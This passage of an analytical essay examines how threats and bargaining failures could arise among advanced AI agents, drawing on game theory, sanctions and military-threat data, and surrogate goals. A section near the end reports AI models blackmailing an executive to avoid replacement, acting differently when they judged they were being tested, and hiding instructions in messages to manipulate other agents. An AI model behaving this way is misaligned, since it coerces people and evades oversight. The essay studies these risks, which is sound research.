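The assumption about overlapping ranges matters most for threats. If Red and Blue both know that carrying out the threat would cost Red something and hurt Blue, they know both would do better if Red dropped it for nothing than if it carried it out. This is like a sale in which the buyer is certain to value the object more than the seller does, so the theorem doesn't make failure unavoidable. A fixed price of zero would prevent every execution. Red may still reject this because it expects to get more by making a risky demand, as A does when it asks for $70. The theorem does apply if Red might gain more from carrying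 out the threat than Blue could offer to prevent it, perhaps because Red wants a reputation for carrying out threats or enjoys harming Blue.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that neither party can prove what its valuation is. Very capable AI systems might be able to.

### What disclosure and binding promises would fix

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton applies Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities or better. He argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off only if they have private information they don't disclose, can't commit to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate even though peaceful settlements are available.

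If agents can prove facts about themselves, they may have an incentive to reveal everything. The agent most willing to fight proves that it is, because this gets it a better deal. Others can then infer that anyone who stays silent is less willing to fight, so the next most willing agent also does better by proving its position, and so on. This process can stop if the proof would expose something else. A state might want to reveal how strong its army is but not the secret technology that makes it strong.

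AGIs could share private information by making copies of themselves that inspect one another and report back only what the originals need for a deal. They could also commit to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton reports that an efficient equilibrium always exists if agents can disclose information on condition that the other side promises not to misuse it, and can make such promises binding. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own strategy, and an efficient equilibrium avoids wasteful conflict. If these were the only considerations, problems of private information and commitment would disappear among sufficiently advanced agents.

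A reader of the series asked how an agent would know that it had received a true copy of its counterpart. Others wondered whether a copy might notice it was being simulated and hide its preferences, or whether giving others access to one's code would be dangerous. One of the authors agreed that ignoring such problems makes it easy to overstate the case for optimism. The author knew of no work on programs that read each other's code that explains how a program could confirm that the code is genuine. The series had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in ways that humans can't foresee, but the author accepted that they might equally find new ways to deceive one another. The optimistic case therefore depends on a guess about whether verification will improve faster than forgery.

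Clifton gives further reasons these tools might not be enough. In the early years of AGI, a system might be able to start a destructive conflict before it can design a transparent successor or inspect an opponent. It might also fall behind its rivals while making itself more transparent. Much later, a large civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that nobody could discover it without simulations that use a lot of computing power. Either limit could leave agents with much the same problem as the governments of 1914.

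Even if perfect disclosure and commitment would prevent these conflicts, small improvements in these abilities could also make things worse. An agent that can commit more credibly may be more willing to commit to threats. X, the share of threats that threateners carry out, could therefore rise for a while as agents become more capable.

Some agents may also mind conflict less, or not at all. In Clifton's extreme cases, an agent wants only to frustrate another, or would rather punish its opponent forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. He thinks these cases are quite unlikely, but milder versions also narrow the bargaining range. In Fearon's example, each state would accept $30 rather than fight. If one state also valued every dollar the other lost at 50 cents, it would refuse anything below about $43. A taste for gambling has a similar effect. Honest disclosure would reveal such preferences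 to the other side without removing them.

### Commitment races

Binding commitments create their own coordination problem, because an agent often has to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, called this the commitment races problem. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each driver wants to do it first. If both throw their wheels away at the same moment, they crash.

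Take the earlier payoffs for chicken, with 2 for each driver if neither commits, 5 for a driver who commits alone and -100 each for a crash, and let a driver who swerves get 0. Committing then gains 3 or loses 100, so if *q* is the chance that the other driver commits, it pays on average when

*3(1 − q) > 100q*, or *q* < 3/103, which is about 2.9%.

If both drivers think the other has less than a 2.9% chance of committing, both commit and they crash, even though each decision is reasonable given that driver's beliefs. If instead both know exactly how likely the other is to commit, the game has an equilibrium in which each commits 2.9% of the time, and they crash in about one encounter in 1,200. Accurate beliefs about the other side are therefore very valuable when conflict is ruinous.

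When a crash does little harm to either driver, accurate beliefs help much less. If each driver lost only 1 in a crash, a driver would be better off committing as long as *q* was below 75%. In the corresponding equilibrium, each driver commits 75% of the time, and they crash in 56% of their encounters.

Greater intelligence may not solve this problem. A driver who waits to learn more about the other may find that the other has already committed. Two civilisations that have never met can't see each other's commitments, and both may have committed long before they make contact. Clifton concludes that agents will sometimes have to commit under uncertainty, however good they are at disclosing information and making commitments.

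Clifton suggests a way to reduce the problem. Agents could include in their commitments an agreement to use a second bargaining procedure if their demands turn out to be incompatible, and a third if the second fails. This works only if each agent allows for it when it first commits, and an agent in a hurry may not. This is one reason Clifton wants human overseers to have instructions on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to discourage in early AI systems.

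### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to war between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong in this case.

Humans and AI systems would find it hard to agree about who would win a war between them. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't translate into a probability of victory, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal if both sides were equally unsure, but Goldstein argues that they would disagree about the odds, partly because they may analyse evidence differently and partly because many people may refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent.

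Power would also be shifting quickly towards the AI side, as in the ten-year example, and some of the obvious bargains would shift it further. AI systems would become a little more powerful if humans let them improve themselves a little, and weaker if the systems accepted an off switch. Either way, one side would have to give up some of the power it would need to enforce the rest of the deal.

Goldstein's last cause, missing focal points, affects how bad a war becomes once it has started. Schelling observed that enemies can limit a war without negotiating if there are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it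 thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can be that confident because each has cities and civilians that the other could harm. AI systems may have neither, so humans may have no equivalent restraint to offer in return.

This is a good argument that the early period would be dangerous, but it covers a limited range of cases. Goldstein excludes AI systems far stronger than humanity, since they would have little reason to bargain with us. The power shifts he describes would also matter less between mature civilisations whose technology had stopped improving. And war differs from executing a threat to create suffering, because most of the suffering in the wars he describes would be incidental, as when Red bombs Blue's habitats to seize them.

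### Making failure less harmful

A surrogate goal, which Baumann proposed in 2017, is meant to make failed bargaining harmless, whereas the devices discussed so far are meant to prevent the failure. In Clifton's example, designers build an AI system that responds to a threat to simulate clouds just as it would to a threat against what its overseers care about. A threatener can then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat wastes some computing power but causes no suffering.

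The table gives invented payoffs for Red and Blue. Blue's AI agent treats clouds as being as bad as the torment of a billion minds.

| Outcome | Red gets | Blue's agent acts as if Blue gets | Blue really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue concedes | 9 | -10 | -10 |
| Blue refuses and Red creates suffering | -1 | -100 | -100 |
| Blue refuses and Red simulates clouds | -1 | -100 | 0 |

Suppose Blue's agent concedes to either threat 60% of the time, and Red always follows through on a refusal. Red gets 5 on average whichever threat it makes. Blue loses 46 on average if Red threatens suffering, but only 6 if Red threatens clouds. Red gives up nothing, unlike under a policy of refusing all threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* cites this as an advantage of the approach, and adds that the designers don't need to work out each side's bargaining strength.

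With these payoffs Red has no reason to prefer one threat to the other, so Blue should choose a surrogate that Red loses slightly less by carrying out. If Red loses 0.9 instead of 1 by simulating clouds, its average rises to 5.04. By the threshold formula, this will also lead a few more agents to make threats, but they will be threatening to simulate clouds.

Blue could instead push Red towards clouds by making its agent less responsive to threats of suffering. *Implementing surrogate goals* notes that this could backfire if an incompetent threatener ignores the surrogate and threatens suffering anyway, because the agent's changed response to that real threat may be worse than its original one. The paper therefore studies agents that respond to both threats in the same way.

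The surrogate goal works only if it governs what Blue's agent actually does and Red can confirm this. If Red threatens clouds, Blue loses 10 by conceding and nothing real by refusing, so it would do better to override its agent at that moment. Red will threaten clouds only if it believes that Blue can't or won't do so. Red therefore faces the same verification problem as before, except that Blue now wants Red to see how its agent works.

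Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is guaranteed however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so nobody has to predict who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied mainly people who send delegates to play a game for them and give those delegates altered payoffs, much as Blue does when it tells its agent to treat clouds as a disaster. The guarantee requires the delegates to play the altered game as they would have played the original.

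DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use a broader definition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In their model, players submit programs that can read each other, and improvements come from what they call renegotiation. Each program first works out what the original programs would have done. If the result would have been wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that both players prefer. If the original programs would have reached an efficient deal, nothing changes. In chicken, two drivers who had both committed to going straight might scrape past each other and lose 10 each instead of crashing and losing 100 each.

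The improvement is safe only if it doesn't make the drivers bolder. If both treat the loss as 10 when they decide whether to commit, committing is the better choice as long as the other driver's chance of committing is below 3/13, or 23%. In the new equilibrium they collide in about one encounter in 19 instead of one in 1,200, so the safety measure lowers each driver's average payoff from 1.94 to 1.54. The drivers avoid this only if they choose their original programs as though a crash would still mean a loss of 100. A surrogate goal provides this protection automatically, because Blue's agent is as averse to clouds as to the real harm.

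Recent papers have tried to extend these results. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) concerns safe improvements that players can identify without settling which equilibrium they will reach. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely the idea applies. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) deals with commitments that others can verify only afterwards. Such commitments might help agents that can't inspect each other's code in advance, provided they expect consequences for breaking their word.

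If powerful agents widely adopted surrogate goals, executed threats could remain common and still cause almost no suffering. In the decomposition, S, the suffering per unit of resources, could fall close to zero even if C, M and X did not change. Optimists therefore don't have to claim that capable agents always reach agreement.

Even a competent target may lack a surrogate goal, although Blue has a strong reason to adopt one and Red has no strong reason to object. Blue has to install the goal before Red commits to a threat, and early AI systems may not be transparent enough for Red to believe that Blue has it. Blue may also worry that the goal will attract threats from agents that would never have threatened suffering, because they had scruples about it or couldn't carry it out. Safe improvements that need both sides to take part can run into another bargaining problem, because there may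 be several outcomes that both prefer to a crash and each side may favour a different one.

Some threateners would also refuse the substitute. A spiteful Red wants Blue to suffer a real loss. A Red without spite may still want to intimidate later targets, like the chain store that fights its first competitors to deter others. If those targets have no surrogate goals, a vast simulation of clouds won't frighten them, and Red may decide it needs to show them real suffering.

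## How often threats are executed and bargains fail in the observed record

The arguments so far are compatible with almost any value of X, the share of threats that threateners carry out. Researchers have measured something close to X for governments, mainly for threats to restrict trade or cut aid. Nobody has a record of threats to create suffering on a cosmic scale. The agents who might make such threats could also be much better than any government at committing themselves and inspecting one another, and some patterns in the record of governments should be more likely than others to hold for them.

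### Sanctions

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more countries threatened or imposed sanctions to make another country change its policy. The sanctions range from tariffs and aid cuts to asset freezes and blockades. Nearly half of the cases are pure trade disputes, and the United States is the main country threatening or imposing sanctions in 48% of the total.

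Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the 1,412 cases, or 60%. This share doesn't measure how often governments carry out refused threats, because some of the 845 cases had no recorded threat, and the 1,412 include threats that worked, which the sender had no reason to carry out.

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) separates the stages. Morgan and Kobayashi kept the 625 cases that began with a recorded threat and had complete data. Their results give several rates that are easy to confuse.

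| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded before any sanctions began | 134 of 625 | 21% |
| Unsuccessful threats that the sender carried out | 285 of 491 | 58% |
| All threats that the sender carried out | 285 of 625 | 46% |
| Yearly country pairings in which a threat led to sanctions | 285 of about 847,000 | 0.03% |

The last row divides by every pairing of one country with another in each year, counted in both directions, for which data were available. The 58% figure leaves out the targets that gave in, so it isn't the chance that a threat ends in sanctions. The 0.03% figure mostly counts pairs of countries that had nothing to quarrel about.

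The chance that a target concedes, *p*, is 21%, and the chance that the threatener follows through after a refusal, *q*, is 58%. X is therefore 46%, about nine times the invented 5% in the decomposition.

The figure for *q* is probably too low. Morgan and Kobayashi count a threat as successful only if the target gave in fully or partly, so their 491 unsuccessful threats include some that ended in a negotiated settlement. If half of the 206 of those that never led to sanctions ended that way, senders carried out 285 of the 388 threats that targets refused, or 73%. X would still be 46%, because a settlement avoids sanctions just as a concession does.

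The rules for closing a case also lower the execution rate. TIES treats a threat as abandoned if nobody mentions the sanctions for a year after the last news report, and if the sender repeats the threat after that, it counts as a new case. A government that makes the same threat three times, years apart, and acts on it only after the third therefore has an execution rate of one in three. To count as a threat, a statement also need only declare that sanctions are possible and identify the offending behaviour, which is a much weaker commitment than binding oneself to carry out the threat.

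A more important difference is that a sender can lift sanctions. Of the 285 targets that came under sanctions, 93 (33%) later gave in at least partly, so imposing sanctions is often a way of continuing the negotiation. The first step of the optimist's argument, that carrying out a refused threat gains nothing, is false if the target may still give way under pressure. Red could likewise torment its billion minds until Blue leaves. That would make Red more willing to start, but some executed threats would also end early and use fewer resources.

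The success rate depends heavily on which outcomes count as successes and which cases are included. Across all TIES cases, including those without a threat, Morgan and colleagues find a rate of 27% if the target has to give in and cases with an unknown or pending outcome count as failures. Excluding those cases raises the rate to 37.5%, and also counting negotiated settlements as successes raises it to 56%.

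The cases are also not all independent. Between 2000 and 2005, the United States threatened many countries to get Americans exempted from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. This campaign accounts for 71 of the period's 186 non-trade cases. A single threatener can therefore shift the average, which is a reason to distrust any small margin of error around 46%.

### Whether worse threats are carried out less often

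*Talking to the Hand* mainly tests the kind of bargaining theory this comparison relies on. In the model it tests, the sender can't tell whether the target is weak and would give in once sanctions began, or tough and would endure them.

If every weak target gave in as soon as it heard the threat, a target that refused would have to be tough, and the sender would see no point in imposing sanctions. But then weak targets would do better by refusing too. Under most conditions the model settles at a point where weak targets refuse some of the time and the sender imposes sanctions some of the time. The sender follows through just often enough to make a weak target indifferent between giving in and refusing. If getting its way is worth *v* to the target, and a short spell of sanctions would do it harm *h*, this happens when

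*q = v / (v + h)*.

A more harmful threat works with a smaller chance of execution. With *v* = 3 and *h* = 1, the sender imposes sanctions on 75% of the targets that refuse, but with *h* = 27 it needs to sanction only 10% of them.

This could support an optimistic view. If Blue considers the threatened suffering a thousand times worse than giving up its half of the star system, Red needs to carry out only about one refused threat in a thousand. The expected harm to a weak target that refuses is *q·h*, which cannot exceed *v*, however terrible the threat. In the decomposition, X would fall as S rose, so multiplying an average X by an average S would greatly overstate the expected suffering.

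Governments don't seem to behave like this. Morgan and Kobayashi found that senders were more likely to impose sanctions when researchers judged that the sanctions would do major or severe damage to the target's economy. Their simplest estimate implies that the rate of imposition rises from about 55% to 66% for issues that were not especially important to the target. That difference is only marginally significant, but becomes larger and clearer once they control for trade, alliances and type of government.

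The model also predicts that targets give in more readily when the issue matters a lot to the sender, since such a sender is more likely to follow through. But when the expected cost to the sender was minor, threats over international security succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with about 23% for other issues. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory expects. They suggest that researchers look instead at how governments enforce their laws and how businesses adjust.

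This test is rough because it sorts expected damage into only two levels and infers an issue's importance from its subject. Governments might also reserve their harshest sanctions for disputes they have already decided to pursue to the end. A superintelligent threatener could calculate *q* much more carefully than a trade ministry, so the equation may describe its behavior better than that of governments. Still, only the equation supports the idea that terrible threats are rarely carried out, and researchers found the opposite in the one setting where they have tested it.

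### Military threats

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which a state demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. Schelling called such threats compellent, as opposed to deterrent threats, which are meant to keep things as they are. Targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41%. Sechser counted partial compliance as failure.

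The remaining 59% does not measure how often threats were executed. Sechser recorded whether the challenger used force at any point in the episode and whether at least 100 people on the target's side died, but his article does not report how often force followed a refusal. Counting the episodes with force would not give that rate either, because challengers sometimes use a little force to show resolve before the target has decided.

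A challenger may intend to fight whatever the target replies. Sechser's examples come from outside 1918–2001, the years his dataset covers. Some observers believe that the Bush administration planned to invade Iraq in 2003 regardless of Iraq's answer, and Austrian leaders in July 1914 hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum and give them a justification for war. By Elhauge's test, these were not contrived threats. Sechser keeps threats in his dataset that may have been insincere in this way, because people often can't tell at the time and removing them would mean relying on hindsight. That is sensible for studying credibility, but an execution rate calculated from his dataset could include wars that the threats did not cause.

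The dataset is more useful as evidence about when targets concede. Challengers that spent more on their military than the target got full compliance less often than other challengers did (36% against 60%). Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded against targets without them in 6 of 33 episodes (18%), compared with 46% of all other episodes. *Standoffs*, a book chapter that analyses more than 200 compellent threats, also finds that nuclear states do no better than others. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

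One explanation is that strong challengers demand too much. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015) examines 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and failed about half the time, most often because its demands threatened the weak state's survival. In 1991, as *Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* recounts, Saddam Hussein was willing to withdraw from Kuwait in an orderly way. But the American deadline would have forced his army to abandon its heavy weapons, exposing Iraq's southern border and endangering his regime, so he faced a ground war he had little chance of winning. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) reports a similar American record for 1991–2018, with as many failures as successes.

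Sechser has argued elsewhere that a target facing a powerful challenger has more reason to worry about its own reputation, and so to stand firm. This is close to Fearon's commitment problem, and it could lead Blue to refuse even a far stronger Red.

Concession rates around 40% or 50% are also unfortunate because, in the earlier model of potential threateners, executions are most common when *p* is 50%. They are almost as common at 41%, where about 24% of potential threateners make and execute a threat if they never bluff.

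Visible preparations seem to make threats more effective. Challengers that mobilised troops or staged military manoeuvres got full compliance in half of 162 episodes, while those that did neither got it in 6 of 48. The preparations may not have caused the difference, because states may mobilise over the issues on which they are most likely to prevail. If the preparations did cause it, agents able to prove their commitments should get more concessions than governments do.

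But better commitment would also end bluffing, which would raise X. If nobody can back down, *q* is 100% and X is the share of targets that refuse. Such agents would execute a smaller share of their threats than sanctioning governments do only if targets conceded more than 54% of the time. Under the stricter definitions of success, the observed rates are lower than that. Anyone who expects perfect commitment to solve the problem must therefore also expect targets to concede much more often, or threateners to avoid the targets that would refuse.

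### Threats missing from the record

To some extent, governments already avoid threatening targets they expect to refuse, which leaves no threat to record. Other targets give in before anyone outside the two governments hears of the threat. Researchers call these selection effects, because the recorded threats are not a random sample of those that states made or could have made.

Suppose there are 1,000 disputes in which one side could threaten the other. In 700, the would-be threatener expects a refusal and does nothing. In 200, it makes a private threat, and the target quietly gives in. In the last 100, it makes a public threat and carries it out in 46 cases, based on the rates in the sanctions data.

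A researcher who sees only the public threats will conclude that X, the share of threats that are executed, is 46%. Counting the private ones lowers X to 46 out of 300, or 15%, but raises M, the share of disputes that lead to a threat, from 10% to 30%. The product of M and X is 4.6% in both cases.

So the product of X and M is easier to measure than either factor, because sanctions and wars are much harder to miss than a discreet concession. Combining an X taken from a dataset of public threats with an M that covers every threat anyone might make would be a mistake, because threats that succeeded quietly would count in M but not in X.

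The compilers of these datasets have to decide which silent threats to leave out. Morgan and colleagues note that the United States has in a sense threatened every country in the world with sanctions if it sponsors terrorists or explodes a nuclear device. Nearly all of these standing threats have no effect on what the country does. Including them would make threats look far more successful than they are, so TIES counts a threat against a country only once that country has broken the law behind the threat.

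The same difficulty is worse for deterrence. Sechser notes that a threat to fight back against an invasion can work without anyone stating it. He cites two studies in which threats to defend a third country succeeded 59% and 50% of the time. Critics of the work behind the 59% figure objected that some of the supposed aggressors might never have planned to attack, which would inflate the success rate. Compellent threats are easier to judge because they succeed only if the target does something it probably would not have done otherwise.

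Some older datasets contain too few successes. Researchers often study threats using lists of military disputes or crises, which leave out quarrels that never came near to fighting, including those where a threat worked at once or the target ignored it. Sechser also criticises an earlier collection of compellent threats for counting every war as a failed threat. It includes the surprise attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria in 1973, although they had made no demand. An estimate based on this collection would put the failure rate too high.

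Governments already choose their targets in a crude way, and agents that can inspect one another should be better at it. This is the best reason in the empirical record to expect a lower X among such agents. It doesn't apply to threateners that want to make an example of a refuser, or that have to commit before they know whom they will meet.

### Haggling, ultimatum games and strikes

Bargaining also fails where nobody makes an explicit threat, and researchers have much larger samples of this. Larsen (2021), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, used about 270,000 transactions at American wholesale used-car auctions. If the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret reserve price, the buyer and seller can haggle through the auction house. Larsen could not observe what a car was worth to either of them, so he estimated the range of possible values from their bids, reserve prices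 and offers. In more than half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The losses came to between a tenth and a quarter of what perfect bargaining could have achieved.

Myerson and Satterthwaite studied this kind of failure, and their best possible procedure lost about 16% in the standard example. The haggling in Larsen's auctions therefore did not do dramatically worse than theory would suggest.

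*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis, 2020) covers offers and counter-offers on more than 25 million eBay listings. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, and the rest ended in delayed agreement or none. But failed negotiations on eBay are a poor model of those between two powers, because the buyer can usually find another seller and very little is lost. Many of the buyers in failed negotiations may also have valued the item less than the seller did, in which case no price would have suited both.

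The ultimatum game gives cleaner evidence, since a rejection always destroys money that both players could have had. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of the offers. But proposers presumably avoid very low offers partly because they expect responders to reject them, so the 16% depends on which offers they choose to make and is subject to the same selection as the sanctions data.

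Better verification should reduce the losses at the car auctions, which arise because each side hides what the car is worth to it. It would do less to prevent rejections in the ultimatum game, where the responder already knows how much money is at stake.

Strikes are closer to executed threats, because a union that strikes gives up wages to impose a loss on the employer. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) examines contract negotiations at large American employers in the 1970s and 1980s. Roughly one negotiation in ten led to a strike. Unions were several times more likely to hold out than to strike, meaning their members kept working under the expired contract during talks.

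It is mildly encouraging that both sides used the less damaging way of putting pressure on each other much more often than the more damaging one, because a surrogate goal would give threateners a similar substitute. But a strike harms the people who call it, and their demands are usually small compared with the value of the whole enterprise. A threatener that risks 2% of a star system's resources to gain half of them has much less reason for restraint.

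### Threats and bargaining by AI models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on threats by AI models, gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

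These percentages measure how often a model makes a threat. They contain no information about X, because the scenario ends before the model would have to decide whether to expose an executive who refuses. They are also a poor estimate of M, because the researchers deliberately built a situation in which blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and most situations offer other options.

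The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. These statements may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. If they do, tests that a model recognises as tests will understate how often it would make threats in real situations.

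Later Claude models resorted to blackmail far less often. From autumn 2025 Anthropic reported rates at or near zero in tests of this kind, although it also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The change came within months, so developers can evidently alter a model's readiness to make threats, at least in familiar scenarios. This is encouraging for systems whose developers try to prevent threats, but it is weaker evidence about systems shaped by other pressures, such as long competition against rivals that reward toughness.

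In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The agents negotiated in recognisably human ways, but some also tried deceptive tactics with no human equivalent, such as hiding instructions in their messages to manipulate the other model. The agents could not prove their intentions or bind themselves to commitments, so the competition can't show whether being able to do so would prevent bargaining failures.

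In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises, where the target of a threat could respond. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, although some reduced their level of violence. Conflicts tended to speed up when both sides found each other's threats credible.

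If this generalised, it would count against the optimist's expectation that a target who believes a threat will give in. With *p* close to zero, X depends almost entirely on how often threateners bluff. But Payne ran only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced the ones he used. The models were also role-playing in a setting where fiction and strategic writing are full of escalation, and their bad choices had no real consequences. The simulation is better evidence that models don't automatically settle than of any particular rate.

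*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate even though they want the same thing. The rates in this section mostly concern conflict. More capable agents may well avoid miscoordination more easily, since nobody gains from it, but an agent that gets more by threatening has no such reason to become more accommodating as it becomes more capable.

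With AI agents, someone may be able to choose *p*. The language-model prompts in the surrogate-goal experiments tell an agent to give in when a threat is credible and severe enough, but another developer could instruct the same model never to give in. Governments can't be configured this way, and their rates of 21% and 41% are averages over many leaders and disputes. If most powerful agents descended from a few systems with the same instructions, the concession rate could end up near zero or near 100%. At either extreme, executions would be rarer than they have been between states, provided that threateners knew which extreme they faced.

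## How much suffering an executed threat could cause

The expected suffering could be large even if threateners rarely carry out their threats, provided each executed threat is severe enough. In the decomposition, severity is the product of R, the share of resources that goes into carrying out threats, and S, the intensity ratio. The invented values were 2% for R and 1,000 for S. Nobody has measured either, but we can work out what would raise or lower them.

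### Why deliberate harm could be worse per unit of resources

When suffering is a by-product, nobody is trying to produce it. Red's engineers want accurate results and would be just as satisfied if the simulated minds felt nothing. A threatener, by contrast, chooses a harm because the target considers it bad. If Blue cares about suffering, any resources Red uses for another purpose add nothing to the threat.

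Suppose 1% of the computing in an engineering simulation goes to minds that suffer, each a tenth as badly as it could. If Red used the same amount of computing entirely for minds suffering as badly as possible, 100 times as many minds would suffer, each ten times as badly. The intensity ratio, which combines both factors, would be 1,000.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman imagined computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure (hedonium) or as much pain (dolorium) as possible per unit of energy. He thought that to someone who adds up pleasure and pain, even very efficient hardware built for other tasks would seem to matter orders of magnitude less. That would make S very large, though Shulman was giving an impression and didn't calculate the difference.

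Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make a related argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future. They think the value produced per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are far better or worse than nearly all the rest. A threatener would look for the worst end of such a distribution, while a by-product could fall anywhere in it. Their evidence includes a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That ratio is far below 1,000, and the survey relied on human memories. But they add that someone who is merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should still have fat-tailed expectations, because the extreme possibilities contribute so much to the average.

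A threatener could instead threaten to destroy something the target values or to withhold a benefit. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay on moral trade, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these threats are less worrying, because threatening to cause harm generally gives more leverage for the same personal sacrifice than threatening to destroy or withhold a compensating amount of good.

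### How much harm a threatener needs

A threatener that can produce suffering efficiently won't necessarily produce more of it, because it only needs enough to make the target concede. Suppose Blue would put all its resources to the best possible use, so that the whole star system would be worth 1 to Blue and conceding half would lose it 0.5. Let *k* be how many times worse Blue considers a unit of resources spent on the worst suffering than a unit spent on the best goods is good. If Red spends a share *R* of the system on carrying out its threat, Blue considers the harm to be *k·R*. If Blue is certain that Red will follow through, it does better to concede when

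*k·R* > 0.5, or *R* > 0.5/*k*.

With *k* = 1, Red would have to commit half the system to gain half, which makes Blue an unattractive target for this kind of threat. With *k* = 100, Red has to threaten to use just over 0.5% of the system, and with *k* = 1,000, only a tenth of that. Blue considers the harm equally bad in these last two cases, so the greater efficiency only reduces how much of the system Red needs. This is a reason to distrust any estimate that sets R and S independently and then multiplies them.

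Red may still threaten far more than the minimum. If Blue thinks there is only a 10% chance that Red will follow through, Red has to threaten ten times as much harm, which raises R from 0.5% to 5% when *k* = 100. Red may also be unsure how much Blue cares. If *k* could be either 10 or 100, Red can be sure of moving Blue only if it assumes *k* is 10, which also takes 5% of the system. If *k* turns out to be 100 and Blue refuses anyway, Red will create ten times as much suffering as it needed to threaten.

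The resources needed to execute a threat discourage this to some extent. By the threshold formula, a threat that demands half the system and would use 0.5% of it if executed is worth making if Blue is more than about 1% likely to concede. If execution would use 5%, the threshold is about 9%. Red therefore has only a weak reason to use less, since even the larger threat could be worth making when Blue is very likely to refuse.

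An executed threat may also cause little suffering, since a threatener picks whatever its target minds most, and that may not be suffering. One commenter on Shulman's post argued that threats of extreme pain are most likely where powerful factions want to fill the universe with pleasure, because rivals could then extort resources from them, and that nobody would have a reason to make dolorium if the powerful cared only about survival and reproduction. The same commenter expected open competition to keep both hedonium and dolorium scarce, since groups that made either would lose ground to groups that put their resources into growth. If the target has adopted a surrogate goal, the threatener can aim the harm at something that can't suffer.

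Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme pain would be any more common than promises of extreme pleasure. A target with *k* = 1 should respond equally to either. But someone who makes a promise has to spend resources fulfilling it when it works, while someone who makes a threat has to spend resources carrying it out only when it fails. If *k* is 100, a unit of threatened pain also moves the target 100 times as much as a unit of promised pleasure. Threats therefore have an advantage, unless retaliation or the loss of future cooperation offsets it.

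### One per cent of the future's resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between groups with different values is the most promising route to a very good future. They discuss threats because groups that can bargain can also extort. A threatened group will probably consider the world worse than if the threatener had never existed, whether or not it gives in.

In another footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, even the worst such threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same threats make the future's overall value negative.

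The general formula is easy to derive. Let the best possible use of all resources be worth 1, and let the worst possible use be worth −*k*. If a share *s* goes into executed threats of the worst kind and the rest is used perfectly, the future is worth

*V* = (1 − *s*) − *k·s* = 1 − (1 + *k*)*s*.

Each unit of resources spent on threats loses the good it could have done and adds harm on top, which is why 1% turns into 2 points when *k* = 1. The value reaches zero at a break-even share of

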